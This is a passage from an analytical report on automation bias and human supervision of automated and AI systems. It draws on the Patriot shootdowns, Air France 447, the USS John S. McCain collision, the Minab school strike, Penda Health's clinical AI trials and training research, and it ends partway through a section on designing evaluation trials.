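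The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, and that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

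John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's effort to improve Patriot operators' vigilance. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a safeguard that commanders introduced after the loss of the Tornado. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. They apparently wanted a second look at each target.

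Then interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor used its own seeker in the last part of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, it hit the F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

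The crews made different mistakes. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification of a real aircraft. In the other shootdown, the tactical director gave an order that would have been harmless if the system had been in another mode, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within a defence network of some 60 Patriot batteries, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile.

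Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on two of 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements, so the same two shootdowns made up 18% of them.

The difference comes from how rare real missiles were. Suppose the software recognises all *M* hostile missiles and also mistakes a share *q* of *F* friendly flights for missiles. The share of its missile warnings that are really friendly aircraft is then

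*Fq* / (*M* + *Fq*).

If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 10,000, it will produce about four false warnings in 41,000 friendly flights. With nine real missiles, 31% of its warnings will be false. In a hypothetical war with 200 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, only about one warning in 2,000 would be false. A crew that fired at every warning would seriously endanger its own side in the first war, although it would almost always be right in the second.

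Counting flights also understates the opportunities for error, since several batteries could each observe the same aircraft repeatedly. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. At one error per million observations, three million observations would produce about three errors.

The F/A-18 doesn't quite fit this calculation, because the software reported a missile where there was nothing, rather than misidentifying the aircraft as one. The number of friendly aircraft still mattered, since an interceptor fired at nothing is more likely to hit a friendly aircraft when more of them are flying.

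One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could reasonably accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. But Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where there were more aircraft and they were harder to tell apart from missiles. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode.

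That changed after the 1991 Gulf War. During the war, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to manage each engagement themselves. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the Army became overconfident, then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. The Defense Science Board found that by 2003, Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only a few missiles, and many coalition aircraft were in the air.

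### Warnings from earlier tests

The Patriot shootdowns suggest that better trials are not enough. The Defense Science Board noted that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley reports that some similar incidents had occurred in operational tests before the war. He had also warned about them in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator told him after the war that he had predicted everything that happened.

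Hawley has an obvious interest in this version of events, and people are more likely to remember warnings that came true. But the evidence from the exercises does not depend on his account. At least part of the problem was that people with the power to act on the test results did not.

The Defense Science Board blamed the identification equipment, the poor links between air defence units, and Patriot's procedures, displays and software. It's hard to say how much each contributed, and the board acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Reliable identification would probably have saved the Tornado. It might not have helped the F/A-18, because the system was engaging a false track, with no aircraft at that position to answer a signal. Better links with other radars might have helped in both cases by showing the crews that no other radar had detected a missile.

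After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but if one had, a battery might have failed to fire despite a correct warning. The Army later gave crews more oversight of engagements and trained them to question the system.

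### Controls in an unexpected mode

Confusion about what mode a machine is in has also contributed to accidents outside combat. Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus A330's flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalls (loss of lift from the wings).

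The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, found that the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The warning then stopped because the computers rejected the extremely low airspeed readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed readings there.

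The destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. It was the US Navy's worst accident in four decades, according to *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the captain had ordered the crew to split steering and speed control between two touchscreen stations. The crew meant to move only the speed control to the second station but accidentally moved the steering too. The sailor at the helm reported that he had lost steering, but it was working at the other station.

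The crew then tried to slow down. The controls for the two propellers were not linked, so at first they slowed only one, which turned the ship further towards the tanker. The collision came about three minutes after the loss of steering. A backup mode had let sailors move the steering without anyone at the other station confirming the change. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on temporary transfer from a ship with different controls. The NTSB attributed insufficient training and inadequate procedures to the Navy's poor oversight.

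The Navy at first blamed the crew and noted in its report that the software had performed flawlessly. That is compatible with the NTSB's findings. The software worked as its designers had intended, but their design made it easy to transfer control of the steering by accident and hard to see where it had gone. *Machine Failing* traces problems like this to the way armed forces buy software. They typically write the requirements first and involve operators only near the end, when changing the design is expensive. This theory is useful because it gives investigators a reason to examine decisions made years before the accident. But they can't use it to determine how much a better interface would have helped a bridge crew who had barely been trained on the one they had.

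### Investigators know how it ended

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch, although the board thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this an obvious example of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how easy it was to foresee. The board knew that the missile on the screen did not exist and could concentrate on the evidence of that, while the director had to attend to other information as well and had very little time.

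Accident investigations also select for cases in which trust led to harm. Patriot crews trusted the software in nine engagements with real missiles and in two that killed friendly airmen. An investigator who studied only those two would naturally conclude that the crews trusted the software too much. That may well be right, but showing it requires comparing the harm with what more cautious crews would have lost by hesitating over real missiles.

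Investigators can reduce this problem by looking for similar events that ended well. The BEA, for example, examined earlier cases in which A330 and A340 crews lost their airspeed readings and landed safely. Such cases help show what was unusual about the fatal flight and what happens on many flights. However, a crew that copes easily may never report the event. For Patriot, the equivalent would be a record of every false track in the war, including those that crews ignored.

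Dekker has argued that investigators are particularly tempted to conclude that people "lost situational awareness" when they already know how events ended. That would be true of both the Air France pilots and the McCain's bridge crew, but it doesn't help a designer decide what to change. A more specific finding, such as "He thought the steering had failed when it had moved to the next station", suggests a clearer display and a confirmation step. The Defense Science Board used the term "situational awareness" more helpfully than most, because it applied it to the air defence network as a whole rather than to anyone's state of mind. It blamed the network's lack of situational awareness and specified the missing communication links and the inability to match one radar's tracks with another's.

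### From programmed rules to machine learning

The Patriot, A330 and McCain accidents all involved conventional automation, which followed rules that engineers had written. They are therefore not evidence of the failure rate of systems that learn their behaviour from data.

The lessons about people probably carry over best to AI. A crew with one minute to decide is under the same time pressure whether a written rule or a neural network classified the target. Crews who haven't been trained to recognise false alarms will also be unprepared for them. Hawley's warning that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated applies however the software works. *Machine Failing* argues that military AI will still be software, bought by the same institutions, so past failures are a good place to start.

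The lessons about the machine transfer less well to learned models. Hawley called Patriot's rules brittle because they handled ambiguous situations badly. A learned classifier may cope better with ambiguity, but it is harder to repair. Once investigators had found that Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, engineers could in principle narrow it. With a learned model, they might reproduce the mistake without being able to identify its cause, and retraining could introduce mistakes elsewhere.

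### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, puts the death toll at 157 or more. At least 123 of the dead were children. The role of AI in the strike is unresolved because the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

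Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause of the Minab school strike. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and American targeting data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In March, Time (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Commercial satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by about 2017 and a football pitch by 2018. An analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Three sources told CNN that commanders had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

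The main account of AI's role comes from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, the Palantir system also used in the Morocco exercise. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

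If the officials are right, automation bias led to an error of omission, because staff assumed that Maven would have warned them and did not check for themselves. Palantir could also be right that the software did what it was supposed to do. A person familiar with the work said that the company has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and that the function has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though it might not have caught this error.

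The site was entered into Maven with other potential targets and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day, but public accounts don't establish how much of that selection the software made. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame. It also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude, which works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI independently decided to attack the school.

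People working from the same database without AI could have chosen the same building, but AI may have made the mistake more likely by speeding up the work. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. If one entry in 200 were dangerously out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would contain five such entries, and staff would have less time to find each one. Staff could have used the time saved for checking, but the officials described a demand for an overwhelming attack, which compressed the schedule.

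The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for risks to civilians by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, but a planner who wrongly trusts the software is much more dangerous when nobody else checks the target.

The people describing the strike also have reasons to emphasise different causes. Palantir would prefer the problem to be the data, while military officials may prefer to blame software or political pressure for speed rather than their own failure to look at a recent photograph. United Nations investigators held the United States responsible, finding that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". The Defense Department declined to comment on their report.

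The strike has become central to the debate over AI targeting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions. Their warning fits the evidence from Patriot, where people could stop an engagement but had little time and poor information. In an October letter, described in FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, two members of Congress cited the strike on the school as an example of AI misuse, along with a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. They suggested that the military may have acted on a chatbot's faulty advice, but the public evidence does not show this.

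A single disaster can't refute the argument that AI targeting should spare civilians by improving analysis. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. According to its title, civilian harm increased when AI arrived, but that alone wouldn't show that AI caused the increase, because the number and kind of strikes may have changed at the same time.

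In October, the Pentagon said its investigation was still going on, while officials had told colleagues they planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft bills in both houses of Congress seek to force its release. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) want legislators to question defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. It would be particularly useful to learn how many other targets on the list also rested on outdated intelligence, and how many of those errors people caught before anyone fired.

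## Training studies: what changes when people are prepared for the tool

The Patriot crews had not practised recognising false alarms, and the Air France pilots had not practised flying manually at high altitude. Better training seems an obvious remedy for both. Organisations often train staff when they introduce a new tool, so comparing performance before and after can't show which made the difference. To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to give everyone the same tool and train some of them differently.

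Training studies also have to test people on both correct and wrong advice, because training that helps people catch a larger share of the AI's errors may also lead them to overrule more of its correct answers. A course that simply taught people to distrust the AI could appear highly effective in a test that contained only errors.

### Meeting failures during training

People seem to check a machine more if they have seen it fail than if they have only heard that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained people to supervise a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone used the same aid and was warned that it could be wrong, but only half the participants saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, very probably because they had seen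 the aid fail.

Even the people who had seen failures did not check everything they needed to, and the training did not rule out acting on a wrong diagnosis. Someone can check more readings and still miss the one that matters. Suppose one of five readings contradicts a diagnosis. A person who used to check two at random and now checks four has raised her chance of seeing the contradiction from 40% to 80%, but she will still miss it one time in five.

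In later experiments by Manzey's group, some people followed a wrong diagnosis even after calling up the information that contradicted it. They may have looked at the readings expecting confirmation, or looked without taking them in. Training that only gets people to open more screens would not solve this.

The kind of failure people meet in training also matters. In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained some people with software that was always right, some with software that misdiagnosed faults, and some with software that failed to detect them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned that the software could miss a fault, but not that it could misdiagnose one. The groups also finished training with different levels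 of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

A dispatcher who has practised only with false alerts may therefore be badly prepared for a cardiac arrest that produces no alert. Trainers should include both kinds of error, but they will find it hard to make failures as rare as they are in real use. If the AI fails five times in an afternoon of training and then works perfectly for three months, the dispatcher has good reason to check it less, and she may have stopped checking by the time it fails again. Neither experiment followed people for that long.

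### Teaching doctors about AI

A course on how language models work and where they go wrong is cheaper than a simulator, and many organisations will rely on one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, of doctors who had already had such teaching. The doctors diagnosed written cases and could choose to consult a language model's recommendations, which were free of errors for one group and included deliberate mistakes for the other. According to *Trust or Verify?*, the registered protocol, 50 doctors enrolled, and the people grading their answers did not know which group each doctor was in.

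Doctors who received the faulty recommendations made less accurate diagnoses. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so its errors very probably caused the difference. This is good evidence that doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its mistakes, even when they are free to ignore its advice.

The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done much worse with the same faulty advice, or just as well. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either sound or faulty advice. If faulty advice lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points among untrained doctors and 10 among trained ones, the course would have halved the loss. The groups given sound advice would show whether trained doctors had started to reject good recommendations.

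The doctors also worked on written cases, where somebody had already selected the relevant facts. In a clinic, a doctor has to decide what to ask and examine, and a wrong suggestion early in the visit could stop her from collecting the evidence that would have contradicted it. She can know that language models make mistakes and still not know which questions she has failed to ask.

### Training crews

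Many people who work with AI have colleagues beside them who might catch what they miss. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested this by comparing students who worked alone with students in crews of two on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the automation and to miss an event that it failed to report. Both crew members had the same automated cues, so this result is similar to the one Baker and colleagues later got by combining the votes of people who had all seen the same misleading sight.

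Some of the students received training about automation bias and the errors it causes. They followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events that the automation didn't report as the other students did. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but to catch an unreported event they would have to keep searching for problems themselves throughout the flight, with nothing to remind them of their training.

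The benefit did not carry over when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the study with airline pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). They found no effect from training or from display prompts to verify the automated information, and automation bias persisted in crews too. The pilots may already have known what the training covered, or a short lesson may not have been enough to change habits formed over thousands of hours. Either way, training that works on students may not help the staff who will use the system.

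Johnson and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of team training in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. Each team had two people and an "autonomous" teammate secretly played by another person. The teams operated a simulated drone and dealt with failures the researchers had planned. Some teams learned about the autonomous teammate's shortcomings so that they would trust it appropriately. Others practised exchanging information at the right time, and a control group received neither training.

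The teams that learned about the teammate's shortcomings kept steadier trust in it across the missions but did not perform better than the control group. The teams that practised communication photographed their targets faster and overcame more of the teammate's failures. This suggests that crews should rehearse what to do when the AI fails, rather than just hear that it might. The results are also another reason not to substitute trust ratings for performance measures. However, a person played the AI teammate, and may have failed more predictably than a real AI does.

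### Patriot and Aegis

On a much larger scale, the US Army and Navy prepared people to use similar automation in very different ways, according to Kahn and colleagues. The Army's Patriot system and the Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, both have a semi-automatic and an automatic mode.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics of Patriot training found that it emphasised rote drills over judgement. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they could do this manually even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual, which called sailors' training "a never-ending process", warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

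Even if the Navy's approach was better, it did not prevent a disaster like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was a military aircraft and descending. This was underreliance, meaning that the crew trusted the system too little.

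Kahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that both approaches carry risks, but the comparison is weak evidence about training. The manual dates from three years after the airliner was shot down, so it can't show how the Vincennes crew had been taught. Under the same manual, sailors also had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they got no correct reply to their identification signal, which does little to teach them to doubt the equipment. Ships and land batteries also face different threats, and nobody has published how many false tracks each service's crews caught.

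After 2003, a general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army responded partly by accepting that Patriot could be wrong. It added incidents like those in Iraq to the training and taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track.

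Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training, which still fell short of what research on expertise suggests for such a complex job. Operators also moved on to other posts before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script in ways they hadn't trained for. Hawley therefore wanted trainers to use difficult cases that would teach crews when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

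His account is expert judgement, not an experiment, and we can't tell from it how much the new training reduced errors, because the Army also changed the engagement procedures. But the continuing problems in off-script tests fit Sauer's laboratory results. In both cases, people seem to have learned to handle the failures they had practised without becoming much better at handling others.

### An AI safety check in Nairobi

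Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to review their notes during each visit. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up means the model found a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to act on.

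WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives the example of Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard signs of a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool at 15 clinics from late January to mid-April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians in each clinic access, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The study reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors who did not know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

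After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. These are substantial improvements, but the published figures imply that the doctors still found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool (35% without it) and treatment errors in about 49% (57% without it).

Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The doctors judged each visit from the clinician's notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote more, typically about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 in the other group. They also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, against 13.0). OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, took part in the analysis and employed several of the researchers. The doctors were not told which clinicians had the tool, which protects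 against some bias, but independent confirmation is clearly desirable.

### What coaching added

In the first month, clinicians had some initial training but little encouragement afterward to use the tool. Penda ran the tool silently for clinicians without access, so it could see which alerts they would have received. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups had at least one part where the last alert was still red, so seeing the alerts apparently made little difference to what clinicians did.

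Penda reviewed the alerts, judged most of them good, and began what it called active deployment. In each clinic, a respected colleague served as a peer champion, who explained how to use the tool well and coached clinicians weekly. Penda measured how often each clinician left alerts red, told them how they ranked among their colleagues, and praised those who did well. It also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, so that alerts would appear before a patient collected the wrong medicine. The share of visits left red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

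The effect on most kinds of error also grew:

| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says Penda's efforts to win over its clinicians were crucial for uptake. That is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A rough comparison of the two periods gives p-values of about 0.04 for history-taking, 0.07 for treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis, so the larger effects might partly be due to chance. The fall in unresolved alerts is more convincing evidence because the group without the tool had no such fall.

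Penda was also repairing the tool during the first month. It had slowed down badly when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers cut the average response time to less than three seconds. They also changed the model's instructions so it would stop recommending tests the clinics didn't offer. Early in the study, red alerts did not always appear. An infant with low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. Some of the later improvement almost certainly came from clinicians receiving alerts they could use.

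The study therefore compares having both the tool and the coaching with having neither. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to give everyone the same working tool and coach a random half of them.

Penda's measure also gave clinicians credit only for responding to alerts. That made sense when they were ignoring good advice, but clinicians could get a perfect score by accepting every alert, including the wrong ones. The measure gave them no reason to look for problems the tool had missed. When the tool's final verdict on the treatment was green, the doctors still found treatment errors in 34% of visits. Korom and colleagues did not test whether coaching made clinicians more likely to accept a green verdict without thinking further.

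### A trial without the added incentives

A randomised trial that focused on patients' health began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. This time, nobody added incentives to use the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice during the tool's development but had no role in designing or analysing the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

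The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and dying. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reported a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

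The adjustment was reasonable, because patients in the two groups were distributed very unevenly among the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. Still, it is uncertain whether patients benefited. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

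The clinicians' notes did improve. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to judge both the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. This result, from a panel that OpenAI had not chosen, supports the earlier study's main finding and suggests clinicians could benefit from the tool without continued incentives.

However, the clinicians often did not take the tool's advice. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. As in Copenhagen, underreliance seems to have been a bigger problem than overreliance.

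Comparing the two studies can't show that coaching would have led to better results for patients, because the studies measured compliance differently and their clinicians were not randomly assigned to coaching. Many clinicians in the trial had presumably just taken part in the earlier study, so some people in the group without the tool may already have learned from it. That would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

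### Practising without the tool

Training people to supervise a machine doesn't maintain their ability to do its job. Airlines have worried about this longer than most organisations, because pilots use the autopilot for much of a normal flight and have to take over when it disconnects. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still read their instruments and control the aircraft, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

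Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The study did not randomly assign anyone to practise, so it can't show how much manual flying would help. But it suggests an organisation might test the wrong skill. An experienced security analyst may still know how to search the system's logs after a year with an AI assistant, but have become worse at deciding which search to run.

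The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to encourage manual flying when conditions allow, and its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path also recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise it. Pilots can practise on a clear day with little traffic, when a clumsy manoeuvre will do no harm. The choice is harder for hospitals because, if AI helps an endoscopist find growths, the patients she examines without it for practice may be worse off. That practice could still protect later patients if the AI fails or if the loss of skill reported in Poland is real. She could practise finding growths on recorded examinations without putting patients at risk, but she couldn't practise handling the camera that way.

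Simulators can also provide practice, but Hawley warns that routine sessions don't always develop the skills people need in extreme situations. An operator who repeats the same engine failure every six months will get good at handling that failure, but not necessarily others. Varying when and how the automation fails, and what else is going on at the time, would be more useful.

In some jobs, using the tool might improve people's own skills. Among Penda's clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the group without it. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before it flagged them, or at least to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts. Nobody then switched the tool off to see whether the improvement lasted. Pedersen and colleagues did test this kind of change, by taking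 the AI away from endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics.

### Whether training can make people good monitors

If Bainbridge was right that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events, training can't fix the problem. Hawley came close to the same conclusion. He called reliable human supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects, and was no longer sure what adequate training for it would be. On this view, designers should build systems that don't depend on a person noticing a rare error.

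The experiments give this view some support. Training reduced how many wrong instructions students followed, but not how many unreported events they missed, and it had no measurable effect on professional pilots. An organisation that responds to every accident with more training may be blaming its staff for failing at a task that people can't do.

But people still need preparation when a tool is better designed, as Penda found. Clinicians had to ask the first version of its AI tool for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The redesigned version checked every visit automatically, but at first many clinicians still left its warnings unresolved. An air defence system with better displays would also still need a crew who knew what a false track looked like. Design still mattered, because coaching could not have helped clinicians respond to an alert that arrived after the patient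 had left the room.

The evidence that isolates training comes from short experiments in laboratories and simulators. In the air defence units and the clinics, training changed along with procedures or the tool itself. It therefore seems safer to use training to teach people how the system fails, which evidence would expose an error and who does what when the system stops working. Relying on training to keep someone alert through months of correct outputs is much riskier. To maintain alertness, an organisation would do better to change the job, for example by having a second person judge some cases without seeing the AI's answer.

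## Designing trials that predict performance in use

A trial can predict how people will work with an AI tool only if it includes the things that tend to change after a rollout, such as who uses the tool, how busy they are, how often it fails and which cases it handles. No single test can include all of these, so a good trial plan has several stages. Organisers can't plant dangerous errors in real emergency calls, and a simulator leaves out most of a normal working month.

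Suppose an emergency service is considering software that alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Engineers would first run it on live calls without showing anyone the alerts, to learn how often it is wrong. Dispatchers picked at random from the rota would then work simulated shifts, half of them with alerts and half without, and the software would be set to fail sometimes. If the results were good, the service would introduce the alerts in one control room at a time, in random order. Some months later, dispatchers would return to the simulator for a shift without alerts, and the service would keep checking a sample of real calls.

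| Feature of the trial | Mistake it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | Crediting the tool with the skill or enthusiasm of volunteers | Somebody has to cover their shifts |
| A comparison group without the AI | Crediting the tool with gains that would have happened anyway | Some staff wait for a tool that may help |
| Normal workload over several weeks | Overestimating how carefully people check | Simulator time |
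| Seeded failures at a low rate | Approving a tool because it happened not to fail | Many calls for each failure |
| Cases outside the AI's strengths | Assuming that good results on typical cases apply to all cases | Someone independent of the developer has to find them |
| A period without the AI | Overlooking a loss of skill | More simulator time |
| Follow-up after rollout | Missing later changes in the staff, the software or the calls | Audits for as long as the tool is in use |

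### Comparing people with and without the tool

People can perform worse with an imperfect aid than with none, and a trial can reveal this only by including a comparison with unaided people. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2005 experiment in which air traffic controllers performed better without a conflict detector than with an imperfect one.

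In the Copenhagen trial, what dispatchers learned from the alerts may have carried over to calls without them. Assigning whole dispatchers or control rooms to one condition avoids most of this problem, but it makes the trial less precise. Some dispatchers are better than others, so a hundred calls to one person are less informative than a hundred calls to a hundred people. If each person takes *m* calls, and a share *r* of the variation in results is due to differences between people, then *N* calls are worth about

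*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 60 dispatchers taking 100 calls each, and *r* at an invented 5%, the trial's 6,000 calls are worth only about 1,000. Adding dispatchers therefore helps much more than adding calls per dispatcher.

### How often the AI should fail

A trial needs roughly 96 failures to measure a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level. The cost depends on how rare the failures are. If a simulated shift has 60 calls, the organisers need the following:

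| Failure rate | Calls | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
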